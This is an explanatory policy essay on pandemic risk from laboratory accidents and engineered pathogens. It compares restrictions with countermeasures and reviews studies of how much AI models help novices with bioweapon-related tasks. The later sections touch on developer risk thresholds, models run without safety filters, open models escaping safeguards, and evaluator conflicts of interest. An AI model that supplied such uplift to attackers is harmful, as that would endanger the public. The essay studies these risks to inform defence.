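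The team judged some coronavirus experiments critical for creating the animal models that drug and vaccine developers need, but found that scientists had alternatives to other experiments. Ten years later, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that such work had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but that there was no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines. Lipsitch and Galvani argue in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) that benefits can justify a risk to human life only if no safer method would provide them.

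Gryphon's comparisons are more reliable than its estimate of absolute risk. Klotz (2015) reports in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that the firm knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories over 20 years, so it assumed that three had gone unnoticed. From that assumption, it estimated that the laboratories would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

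Gryphon's assumed rate of three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years was not unreasonable. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, explain that a record with no infections is still compatible with a true rate as high as three divided by the number of laboratory-years. For 100 laboratories over 20 years, that limit equals Gryphon's rate. But the limit holds only if laboratories report every infection, and Lipsitch and Inglesby say that infections are usually under-reported.

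Klotz used Gryphon's figures to estimate the risk from one laboratory working on bird flu viruses that spread between mammals:

- The chance of an infection in an ordinary influenza laboratory is 0.15 percent a year.
- A laboratory with the precautions used for SARS has 0.03 times that risk.
- About 0.4 percent of infections would lead to a pandemic.
- A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed 5 percent of those infected would cause about 90 million deaths.

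The first three figures give a chance of about one in 5.6 million per year. Multiplying that by 90 million deaths gives an expected 16 deaths for each year the laboratory operates. Klotz doubted that any ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 16 people a year. He also thought the true figure could be 50 times higher, because an infected worker might start a pandemic more easily than Gryphon assumed.

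Other estimates differ far more widely.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby's 2014 estimate, quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research* | One laboratory for one year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Klotz, using Gryphon's figures | One laboratory for one year | 1 in 5.6 million, or about 1 in 110,000 with his correction |
| A later estimate by Klotz | 14 laboratories for five years | About 1 in 40 |
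| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, scaling up Gryphon's figures | Accidents and misuse worldwide for one year | 0.016 to 0.8 percent |
| Fouchier's 2015 estimate | H5N1 research with his laboratory's precautions | Once in 33 billion years |

Fouchier (2015) pointed out in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* that his staff worked in pairs, used sealed cabinets and were vaccinated against H5N1. Those precautions must make an accident less likely than in an average laboratory. But the estimate of 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe, and no safety record is long enough to support it. A single overlooked fault that defeated several precautions at once would make the risk far higher than estimated.

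American laboratories reported 11 infections with select agents between 2004 and 2010, none of which spread to anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns what happens after a worker is infected. Gryphon estimated that an infection with seasonal influenza would have about a 2 percent chance of causing a local outbreak. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2 and found that 42 percent of infections led to an outbreak of at least 50 people.

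Cohen and colleagues also found that testing staff once a week, which high-containment laboratories do not routinely do, would reduce the chance of such an outbreak by 29 to 52 percent. Testing would restrict research much less than a funding ban because the work could continue, but it would not prevent deliberate misuse. After finishing the assessment, two of Gryphon's staff published *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), a call for more basic research on biosafety. The range of accident estimates supports their argument.

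### One equation for both strategies

A simple equation shows how countermeasures and restrictions interact:

Expected yearly loss = (*N* + *H*(1 − *r*)) × *L* × (1 − *d*)

*N* is the yearly rate of natural pandemics, and *H* is the yearly rate of pandemics that people cause by accident or on purpose. *L* is the number of deaths per pandemic, *r* is the share of human-caused pandemics that restrictions prevent, and *d* is the share of deaths that countermeasures avert.

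Suppose, for illustration, that the annual chance of a natural pandemic is 1 percent, the annual chance of a human-caused one is 0.2 percent, and each pandemic kills 10 million people. With neither restrictions nor countermeasures, the expected loss is 120,000 deaths a year. Restrictions that prevent half of the human-caused pandemics would save 10,000 lives a year, and restrictions that prevent all of them would save 20,000. Countermeasures that avert 30 percent of deaths would save 36,000, because they also work against natural pandemics.

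Each strategy saves fewer lives when the other is also working. If countermeasures already avert 30 percent of deaths, restrictions save 7,000 lives a year instead of 10,000. If restrictions are already in place, countermeasures save 33,000 instead of 36,000. Using both saves 43,000 lives a year, which is more than either saves alone but less than the 46,000 expected from adding their separate effects.

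The ranking of the strategies depends on the starting numbers. The next table shows how many lives each strategy would save if a government used it alone, with *r* at 50 percent and *d* at 30 percent unless the row lists another value. Where natural and human-caused pandemics differ in deadliness or in how well countermeasures work against them, the calculation uses separate values of *L* and *d* for each.

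| Assumption | Lives saved per year by restrictions | Lives saved per year by countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10,000 | 36,000 |
| Countermeasures work only against human-caused pandemics | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Human-caused pandemics are as common as natural ones | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| They are as common, and countermeasures fail against them | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Human-caused pandemics kill ten times as many people | 100,000 | 90,000 |
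| They kill ten times as many, and countermeasures avert only 5 percent of those deaths | 100,000 | 40,000 |

Much of BioShield's stockpile resembles the second row, so the argument that defences also protect against natural outbreaks applies mainly to platforms, broad antivirals and hospital capacity.

The 50 percent figure for restrictions is probably too high, at least for rules made by one country. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a quarter of the relevant research is done in the United States, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. If risk is proportional to the amount of research, even a fully effective ban on federal funding would prevent only about 19 percent of research-related pandemics. Restrictions would then save about 38,000 lives a year in the last row of the table, slightly fewer than countermeasures.

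The value of *d* is just as uncertain, since it would be far higher for the COVID-19 vaccines than for tecovirimat against mpox.

The equation also has *r* and *d* as independent, although security rules can slow the development of vaccines and drugs. With the starting numbers, restrictions would cause more deaths than they prevented if they cut the share of deaths that countermeasures avert from 30 percent to less than about 24 percent. Accidents in defensive research would cancel the benefit of the countermeasures only if they more than tripled the rate of human-caused pandemics. If such pandemics killed ten times as many people, a rise of about 64 percent would be enough.

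A government deciding how to spend its next dollar also needs to know what each improvement costs. With the starting numbers, averting one more percent of deaths saves 1,200 lives a year, and preventing one more percent of human-caused pandemics saves 200. Countermeasures are therefore the better purchase unless averting that percent of deaths costs more than six times as much as preventing that percent of pandemics. Funding bans and screening rules cost the federal government little, so they can be worthwhile even when they save far fewer lives, as long as they don't stop much useful research.

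### When the worst cases dominate

The case for restrictions is strongest for people who worry most about extreme catastrophes. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Their median estimate of the chance that a pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 was 5 percent for a natural pandemic and 10 percent for an engineered one. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 0.05 percent from a natural pandemic and 2 percent from an engineered one.

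If those numbers were right, restrictions that halved the risk of engineered pandemics would prevent as many billion-death disasters as countermeasures that stopped a third of all such disasters. Restrictions would have a much larger advantage in preventing extinction. But the participants had no relevant record to learn from, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes may be unusually worried about them.

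Of the published models, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's is the most similar to the equation above. They assumed that spending $250 billion over a century to strengthen health systems around the world would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 percent. They expected the same spending to reduce the risk of extinction by only 1 percent, because someone who wanted to kill everyone would design a pathogen to defeat countermeasures.

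They still found that reducing extinction risk was at least 100 times more cost-effective than reducing ordinary attacks, because they counted about 10<sup>16</sup> years of life that future generations would lose. When they discounted future benefits at 5 percent a year, the version based on Gryphon's accident estimates gave a cost of $330,000 to $16 million per life-year, which is poor value compared with ordinary health care. The result therefore depends heavily on how much a government values people in the distant future. It also depends on a guess, which they call somewhat arbitrary, that one in 10,000 pandemics caused by research would threaten human survival.

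### Developing the defences first

The equation describes a single year, but the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as how well they work. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They recommend looking at how technologies affect one another's risks and changing their timing so that the protective ones come first.

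Suppose that a new technology will make human-caused pandemics possible, with the numbers from the fifth row of the table, and that countermeasures will arrive some years later. Delaying the technology by a year would save 200,000 lives. Getting the countermeasures a year sooner would save 90,000, a third of them from natural pandemics. With the starting numbers, getting the countermeasures a year sooner would save more lives than delaying the technology by a year (36,000 compared with 20,000). Delaying an exceptionally dangerous technology can therefore be very valuable, even if somebody will eventually develop it.

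It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* warns that work on specific countermeasures can produce virus-engineering knowledge that an attacker could also use. It raises similar concerns about large projects that collect animal viruses and study which ones might infect people, although these projects are meant to prevent pandemics. Tools for making vaccines quickly may also be useful for other genetic engineering, so delaying them could harm defenders more than attackers.

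A funder can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing work that needs no dangerous pathogen, such as developing better masks and air filters. The principle is less helpful for judging experiments that might reveal how a virus could evade a vaccine, since attackers and defenders could both use the results.

### Whether biology favours attackers

If attackers have a lasting advantage, a government may get more from preventing attacks than from preparing to treat the victims. An attacker needs only one agent that works, and can choose the time, place and agent after seeing which countermeasures a government has stockpiled. Defenders must prepare for many agents, and a contagious pathogen keeps spreading while they respond. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that if biological weapons become cheap and easy enough to make, offensive capabilities could overtake defensive ones.

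Most attackers have failed so far. In an assessment cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Gryphon counted 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents involving biological agents between 1972 and 2014. Together, these incidents killed six people, five of them in the 2001 anthrax attacks. Obtaining a pathogen is only one of several tasks in carrying out an attack, and a small group working in secret has fewer people, less equipment and less chance to learn from mistakes than the scientists working against it.

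This record is less reassuring about states, which have far more resources. One Japanese attack in China is thought to have started an epidemic that killed 30,000 people. But states have reasons to avoid contagious weapons, which could spread to their own soldiers and civilians.

A small average death toll can also leave out most of the danger. Past chemical and biological attacks suggest that an attack that kills ten times as many people is still about a third as likely. If so, larger attacks account for more of the expected deaths, and a few decades of small attacks provide little information about the total. But it is speculative to extend this pattern from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that would kill billions, because the larger attack would need a pathogen that nobody is known to have made.

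Attackers also face biological limits. More virulent pathogens often spread less easily, and a pathogen that threatened everyone would have to reach remote populations and overcome rare genetic resistance. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that these limits apply to natural diseases, but doubt that they will always apply to deliberately designed pathogens. The Soviet program, for example, worked on agents that were harder to diagnose and treat.

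The advantage also varies with the kind of defence. An attacker can get around a stockpile by choosing another disease, but clean indoor air, good masks, and tests that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen are harder to get around. These defences can also slow an epidemic while scientists develop a vaccine. However, they protect people only if buildings have the equipment and the public uses the masks before the infection has spread widely.

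## AI-assisted biological misuse and the case for subsidising defence

Most small groups that have tried to use biological weapons have failed, often because they lacked the skill to make a pathogen or spread it. An AI system that supplied the missing skill would weaken one of the public's main protections. Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from AI "uplift". They usually measure it by comparing people who can use AI with people who have only the internet.

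### Evidence from novices

AI has helped novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to ten people from non-scientific fields and 47 with technical backgrounds. Some problems took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken without AI, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

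*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps in producing a virus. Of the 77 who could use leading AI models without the usual safety filters, four completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI.

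So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a large reduction and a doubling. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

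If gains of that size multiplied across three tasks, AI would nearly triple the chance of completing all three, but the pooled estimate for the three central tasks together was only 1.3. One likely reason is that people who succeed at one task often succeed at the next, with or without AI.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon's researchers and a consultancy, tested written attack plans instead of laboratory work. It recruited 527 non-experts, 139 of them for the biological scenario, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The study found no material uplift in biology, which was the least worrying of the four weapon types. But the threshold for material uplift was demanding. AI had to improve the plans by at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure,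 both for people who used it from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence of real-world uplift from AI mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI mainly helps with digital tasks and that the need for practical skill remains a substantial barrier. It also cites researchers who think that barrier is overstated.

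The studies by Zhang and Hong used models from 2025, and newer models score higher on tests of biological knowledge. In April 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded every expert score on the group's knowledge tests, though the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the next model set new records on three of four knowledge tests. These scores are a good reason to repeat the laboratory trial with newer models, but they don't show what the result would be.

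### What AI developers say about their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached only the lower threshold. Anthropic had made the same judgment about the earlier Mythos 5, but called it "much less clear" than for previous models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

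OpenAI rates models "High" if they could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and has a higher level called "Critical". It treats the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI says its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is also High but below Critical. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think became the first model to trigger Google DeepMind's early warning for chemical and biological risk.

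These ratings are partly precautionary. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model would help novices, although they had not shown that it would. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that Anthropic's judgment about new weapons depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. Outsiders would find such tests difficult to repeat.

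A company can also make the risk look smaller by choosing a different baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, which was already available, instead of with the internet alone. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. The comparison is sensible for judging what one release adds, but if ten successive models each made novices 10 percent more capable than the last, every release would look minor even though the total increase would be about 160 percent.

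### What changes for countermeasure programs

AI could increase both the number of people who attempt a biological attack and the share who succeed. If it doubled both, successful attacks would become four times as common. Governments would then need to prepare for several attacks close together, and a stockpile sized for one attack might be empty when the next came.

Governments might also get less warning of an attack. Plotters who need a microbiologist have to recruit one, and each person they recruit may talk to the police or make a mistake that someone notices. An attacker who relies on AI needs to recruit fewer people. He still needs materials and equipment, so suppliers can become suspicious, as one did when Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria in 1995.

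Third, AI could change which agents attackers use. BioShield purchases start with an official list of threats, and the products bought specifically address four of the ten biological threats on that list. If attackers chose among the ten at random, those products would be relevant to 40 percent of attacks. If AI put another ten agents within reach, the figure would fall to 20 percent. An attacker who checked what the government had bought could also deliberately choose an agent that none of the products address.

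Extending the stockpile to match would be expensive and slow. At BioShield's average of about $545 million per approved product, 20 more products would cost nearly $11 billion, almost as much as the program has spent since 2004. Tecovirimat took 14 years to get from a threat determination to FDA approval.

AI has not made stockpiles obsolete, though. Anthropic judges current models to be more useful for making known weapons than for inventing new ones. Known weapons are the ones a stockpile can cover, so AI may make vaccines and drugs against anthrax and smallpox more valuable in the near term. The case for moving money away from them gets stronger as models approach the higher threshold.

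BioShield's lessons about paying for development and backing several candidates apply to any agent, as does the value of having tested doses ready. Relying on the Animal Rule is a bigger problem for unfamiliar agents, because nobody can meet its conditions for a pathogen that does not yet exist.

### What AI speeds up

AI is already useful for designing proteins and screening possible drugs. Chan and colleagues describe a model that produced stabilised versions of a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu, and researchers then confirmed these in the laboratory. AI might considerably shorten the kind of research that produced the stabilised spike in the COVID-19 vaccines.

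Faster vaccine design would have made much less difference once the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. Design took only three of the 343 days between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the authorization of Moderna's vaccine, so instant design would have saved less than 1 percent of them. Manufacturing and trials took most of the rest.

The benefit could be larger if AI helped researchers choose better candidates. At the lowest success rates Gouglas and colleagues found, about one vaccine candidate in 22 gets from animal studies through phase 2 trials. If AI doubled the share that passed the animal stage, and the extra candidates did as well in people as the others, the rate would rise to one in 11 and a funder could start with half as many candidates. But a candidate that does well in computer models or protects mice may still fail in people, and AI might only send more candidates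 into expensive human trials.

Delivery is even harder to speed up. In the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, doses of one vaccine existed four months before anyone received it in an efficacy trial. AI could help staff write a trial protocol or prepare documents for a regulator, but it cannot vaccinate someone in a conflict zone or persuade frightened residents to accept a vaccine.

Attackers face the same limits, because they also have to grow, test and deliver something physical. But a defender must also prove that a product is safe and make millions of doses, which an attacker doesn't have to do. Faster design could therefore help attackers more than defenders unless governments also pay for these slower parts of defence.

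### Arming defenders or restricting access first

OpenAI's main response to the risk of AI-assisted biological misuse is to give defenders better tools. On 29 May 2026 it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which offers vetted developers and government partners free use of its biology model. The first partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs countermeasures, and a company that screens DNA orders, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI's new AI offers defense against biological threats*.

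OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) sets out a broader plan that covers access for trusted institutions, faster development of countermeasures, early warning, better diagnosis and response, and measurement of risks and benefits. The company argues that biological capabilities will keep spreading, so defenders should build the best applications before less responsible people can misuse similar models. It does not allow partners to use its models for dangerous gain-of-function research.

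The plan is realistic about the limits of software. OpenAI asks governments to pay for testing facilities, manufacturing and emergency capacity, and mentions masks and clean-air technology as well as drugs, but it does not estimate the cost. Governments would be responsible for most of the expensive work. OpenAI would supply the models and decide who may use them, though it had not published its vetting standards when the program began. Free access is useful, but a health agency that builds its emergency systems around one company's model could become dependent on it, as HHS did on Emergent.

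The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, wants a larger public effort. In July 2026 it made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its long-term biodefense program, as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) explains. The full update, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks for investment in:

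- disease surveillance and forecasting
- diagnostics and the discovery of countermeasures
- tools for tracing where a pathogen came from
- ways to mark and identify AI-designed sequences
- secure facilities for testing AI models before release
- monitoring of DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and similar services

The Commission does not consider company safeguards sufficient, because people can download and modify open models, and some AI-designed sequences can escape DNA screening. Its account of the threat is more confident than the evidence warrants. It says controlled trials have shown that people with modest scientific training write significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they have AI, but it cites no such trial. Anthropic did find substantial uplift in a similar trial in 2025, but Amazon's much larger study found none in biology.

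Other researchers would restrict dangerous capabilities first. Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should require safety tests of advanced biological models before release. Some developers already impose their own limits. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users and applies biological safeguards to its general-use counterpart, Claude Fable 5.1.

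The argument for this approach is that a restriction can take effect on the day a model is released, while a new vaccine may take years, and that a restriction can also cover agents that have no countermeasure. Safeguards are improving, too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model refused a set of hostile prompts, some of them about biology, more reliably than its predecessors.

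But restrictions work only on models that somebody still controls. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. In another study, 61.5 percent of the leading tools that researchers considered most vulnerable to misuse were fully open source. Leaving out training data is also only a partial solution, since researchers later restored a modest part of the ability that Evo 2's developers had tried to exclude. Broad limits on biological data would also slow scientists designing vaccines.

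People who doubt that AI helps attackers much would be more cautious about both restrictions and new spending. They point out that an attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult procedures, and that studies have repeatedly found small or uncertain effects. On this view, a government that reorganized its biodefense program around AI could neglect the natural outbreaks that occur every year.

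The doubters' argument is strongest against defences that would be useful only in an AI-assisted attack, and much weaker against tests, masks and vaccine platforms that would also help in an ordinary epidemic. Restrictions and defences are compatible, and restrictions may be most valuable for the time they give defenders. If limits on a powerful model delay attackers by a year, the benefit depends partly on what defenders build during that year.

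### The money so far

BARDA's $150 million antiviral prize is the largest new fund for broad defences of this kind, though BARDA did not create it specifically to counter AI misuse. It covers two virus families, one that includes dengue, Zika and West Nile viruses and another that includes chikungunya. ASPR reports that six of the nine first-stage winners are working on the dengue family and three on the chikungunya family. The nine winners share $22.5 million, and the next stage can award up to $52.5 million, which would leave $75 million for later work.

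Private money is also going into the field. The Miami Herald reports that OpenAI put $30 million into Valthos, a threat-detection company, in October 2025 and $15 million into Red Queen Bio, which works on biological risks from AI, a month later. Both sums appear to be totals for whole funding rounds, so OpenAI probably contributed less. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, granted SecureBio $17.2 million to expand a system for detecting unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs.

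These three private sums total $62 million. For 2026 alone, Congress gave $1.9 billion to BioShield and BARDA's advanced development, about 30 times as much. AI developers can pay for promising pilot projects, but their current spending is far too small to replace public funding.

Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* describes a round of grants in which 14 organisations shared $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each. Each could also receive up to $1 million in credit for using OpenAI's models. One recipient, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, will study how experts can share information about AI-related biological threats across borders. Only one of the 14 grants is known to concern biosecurity, so the round adds very little to spending on defence.

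### When AI developers fund their evaluators

The grant to SecureBio creates a conflict of interest, because SecureBio also evaluates OpenAI's models. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has almost the same board. SecureBio might worry that it would lose the next grant if it published a damaging report.

SecureBio has taken sensible precautions. Its detection division, which receives the grant, has a different leader and a separate budget from the division that evaluates AI. The grant gives OpenAI no control over what SecureBio publishes. SecureBio also showed some evidence of independence in April 2026, when it published serious criticisms of GPT-5.5's safeguards while the foundation was still considering its application.

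One critical report cannot rule out that an evaluator's reports are gradually softening, which might happen through a milder adjective or an omitted test. The direct payments may matter more than the grant. OpenAI paid for the GPT-5.5 evaluation, and AI companies commonly pay for such work. The companies also decide who can test a model before release, so an evaluator that refused all their money could still lose access after a harsh report.

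Drug research has long had a similar problem. SIGA paid for the monkey study that supported tecovirimat, and Roche funded work with results favourable to oseltamivir. Those studies were still useful, partly because independent researchers could examine the data or run other trials. Governments could make similar checks possible for AI by paying evaluators from a common fund, guaranteeing them access to models, and having a public institute repeat a sample of the tests.

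Defence funding might give AI companies an excuse to weaken their safeguards or resist regulation. Wastewater monitoring could detect an epidemic earlier, but people would already be ill, so it would be unreasonable to count a grant for monitoring as a substitute for preventing the attack.

### Comparing possible subsidies

A government worried about AI misuse should favour defences that work against many agents, need no dangerous research and also help in natural outbreaks. By those standards, protective equipment and partly tested vaccines look like the best early purchases. Indoor air cleaning could have larger benefits, but its effect on infections is less certain. The table compares six options.

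| Subsidy | Use against an unfamiliar agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine platforms | High, after months of testing and production | Trials and delivery take time |
| Broad-spectrum antivirals | High within the right virus family | None may succeed, and viruses can become resistant |
| Protective equipment | High on the first day | People must have it and wear it properly |
| Indoor air cleaning | High for airborne agents | Little effect on spread by touch or close contact |
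| Early detection | High if the system needs no target chosen in advance | Protects nobody unless officials respond |
| Standby manufacturing | Depends on having a product to make | Idle factories lose skilled staff |

Protective equipment is the simplest defence to buy. At an assumed $30 each, reusable respirators for 20 million essential workers would cost $600 million, only slightly more than BioShield's average cost per approved product. They would protect against any airborne pathogen, including one designed to defeat vaccines. But the government would have to maintain the supply. It released about 85 million N95 respirators from the stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had replaced few of them when COVID-19 arrived.

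**Indoor air cleaning** uses ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light to remove or inactivate airborne pathogens. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air settles at roughly

*C* = *E* / (*k* × *V*)

where *E* is the rate at which infected people release virus, *V* is the volume of the room and *k* is the rate at which virus disappears from the air. Raising *k* from two to six times an hour cuts the concentration by two-thirds. If half of all infections happened through the shared air of treated rooms, and infections fell in proportion, total transmission would drop by a third. That would stop an epidemic in which each patient infects 1.4 others, but not one in which each infects three.

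The physics of cleaning air is well understood, but there is much less evidence on how many illnesses cleaner air prevents in ordinary schools and offices. The equipment also has to be running before people know about an attack. A government could begin with hospitals, care homes and a large trial in schools. Preventing ordinary respiratory infections would repay part of the cost even if no attack came.

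**Early detection** is most valuable for a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone becomes seriously ill. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak 15 days earlier means finding it at one-eighth the size. Systems that sequence all the genetic material in a sample can detect an agent that is not on any list of known threats. False alarms could be a problem, since officials who have closed schools for nothing will hesitate the next time. A detection grant should therefore also pay for laboratories to confirm a signal and for an agreed plan to act on it.

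**Vaccine platforms** have the best record of the six, because of COVID-19. The most useful subsidy would pay for early human trials of prototype vaccines for the main virus families, and for putting some doses in vials. The responses to Sudan and Marburg viruses show how much time this saves. AI makes it more important to cover whole virus families instead of a few named viruses, and to keep several vaccine technologies available. The cancellation of BARDA's mRNA projects made the second goal harder.

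**Broad-spectrum antivirals** could be ready on the first day of an outbreak if the new virus belonged to a family the drug already covered. One of the families BARDA chose includes dengue, which is common, so researchers can test a drug in patients instead of relying on the Animal Rule. But the named viruses spread mainly through mosquitoes, not through the air, and a drug against them may do nothing against influenza or a coronavirus. The $150 million is also far less than the $1 billion or more that Kadlec estimated for developing a single drug, so the winners will need other money for large trials.

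Governments need standby manufacturing if they expect platforms to protect whole populations. But BARDA's idle emergency factories showed the danger of paying for capacity that goes unused. The money would be better spent on regular orders for vaccines that people use, under a contract that gives the government priority in an emergency. Regular production would also let inspectors check whether the staff can make a safe product.
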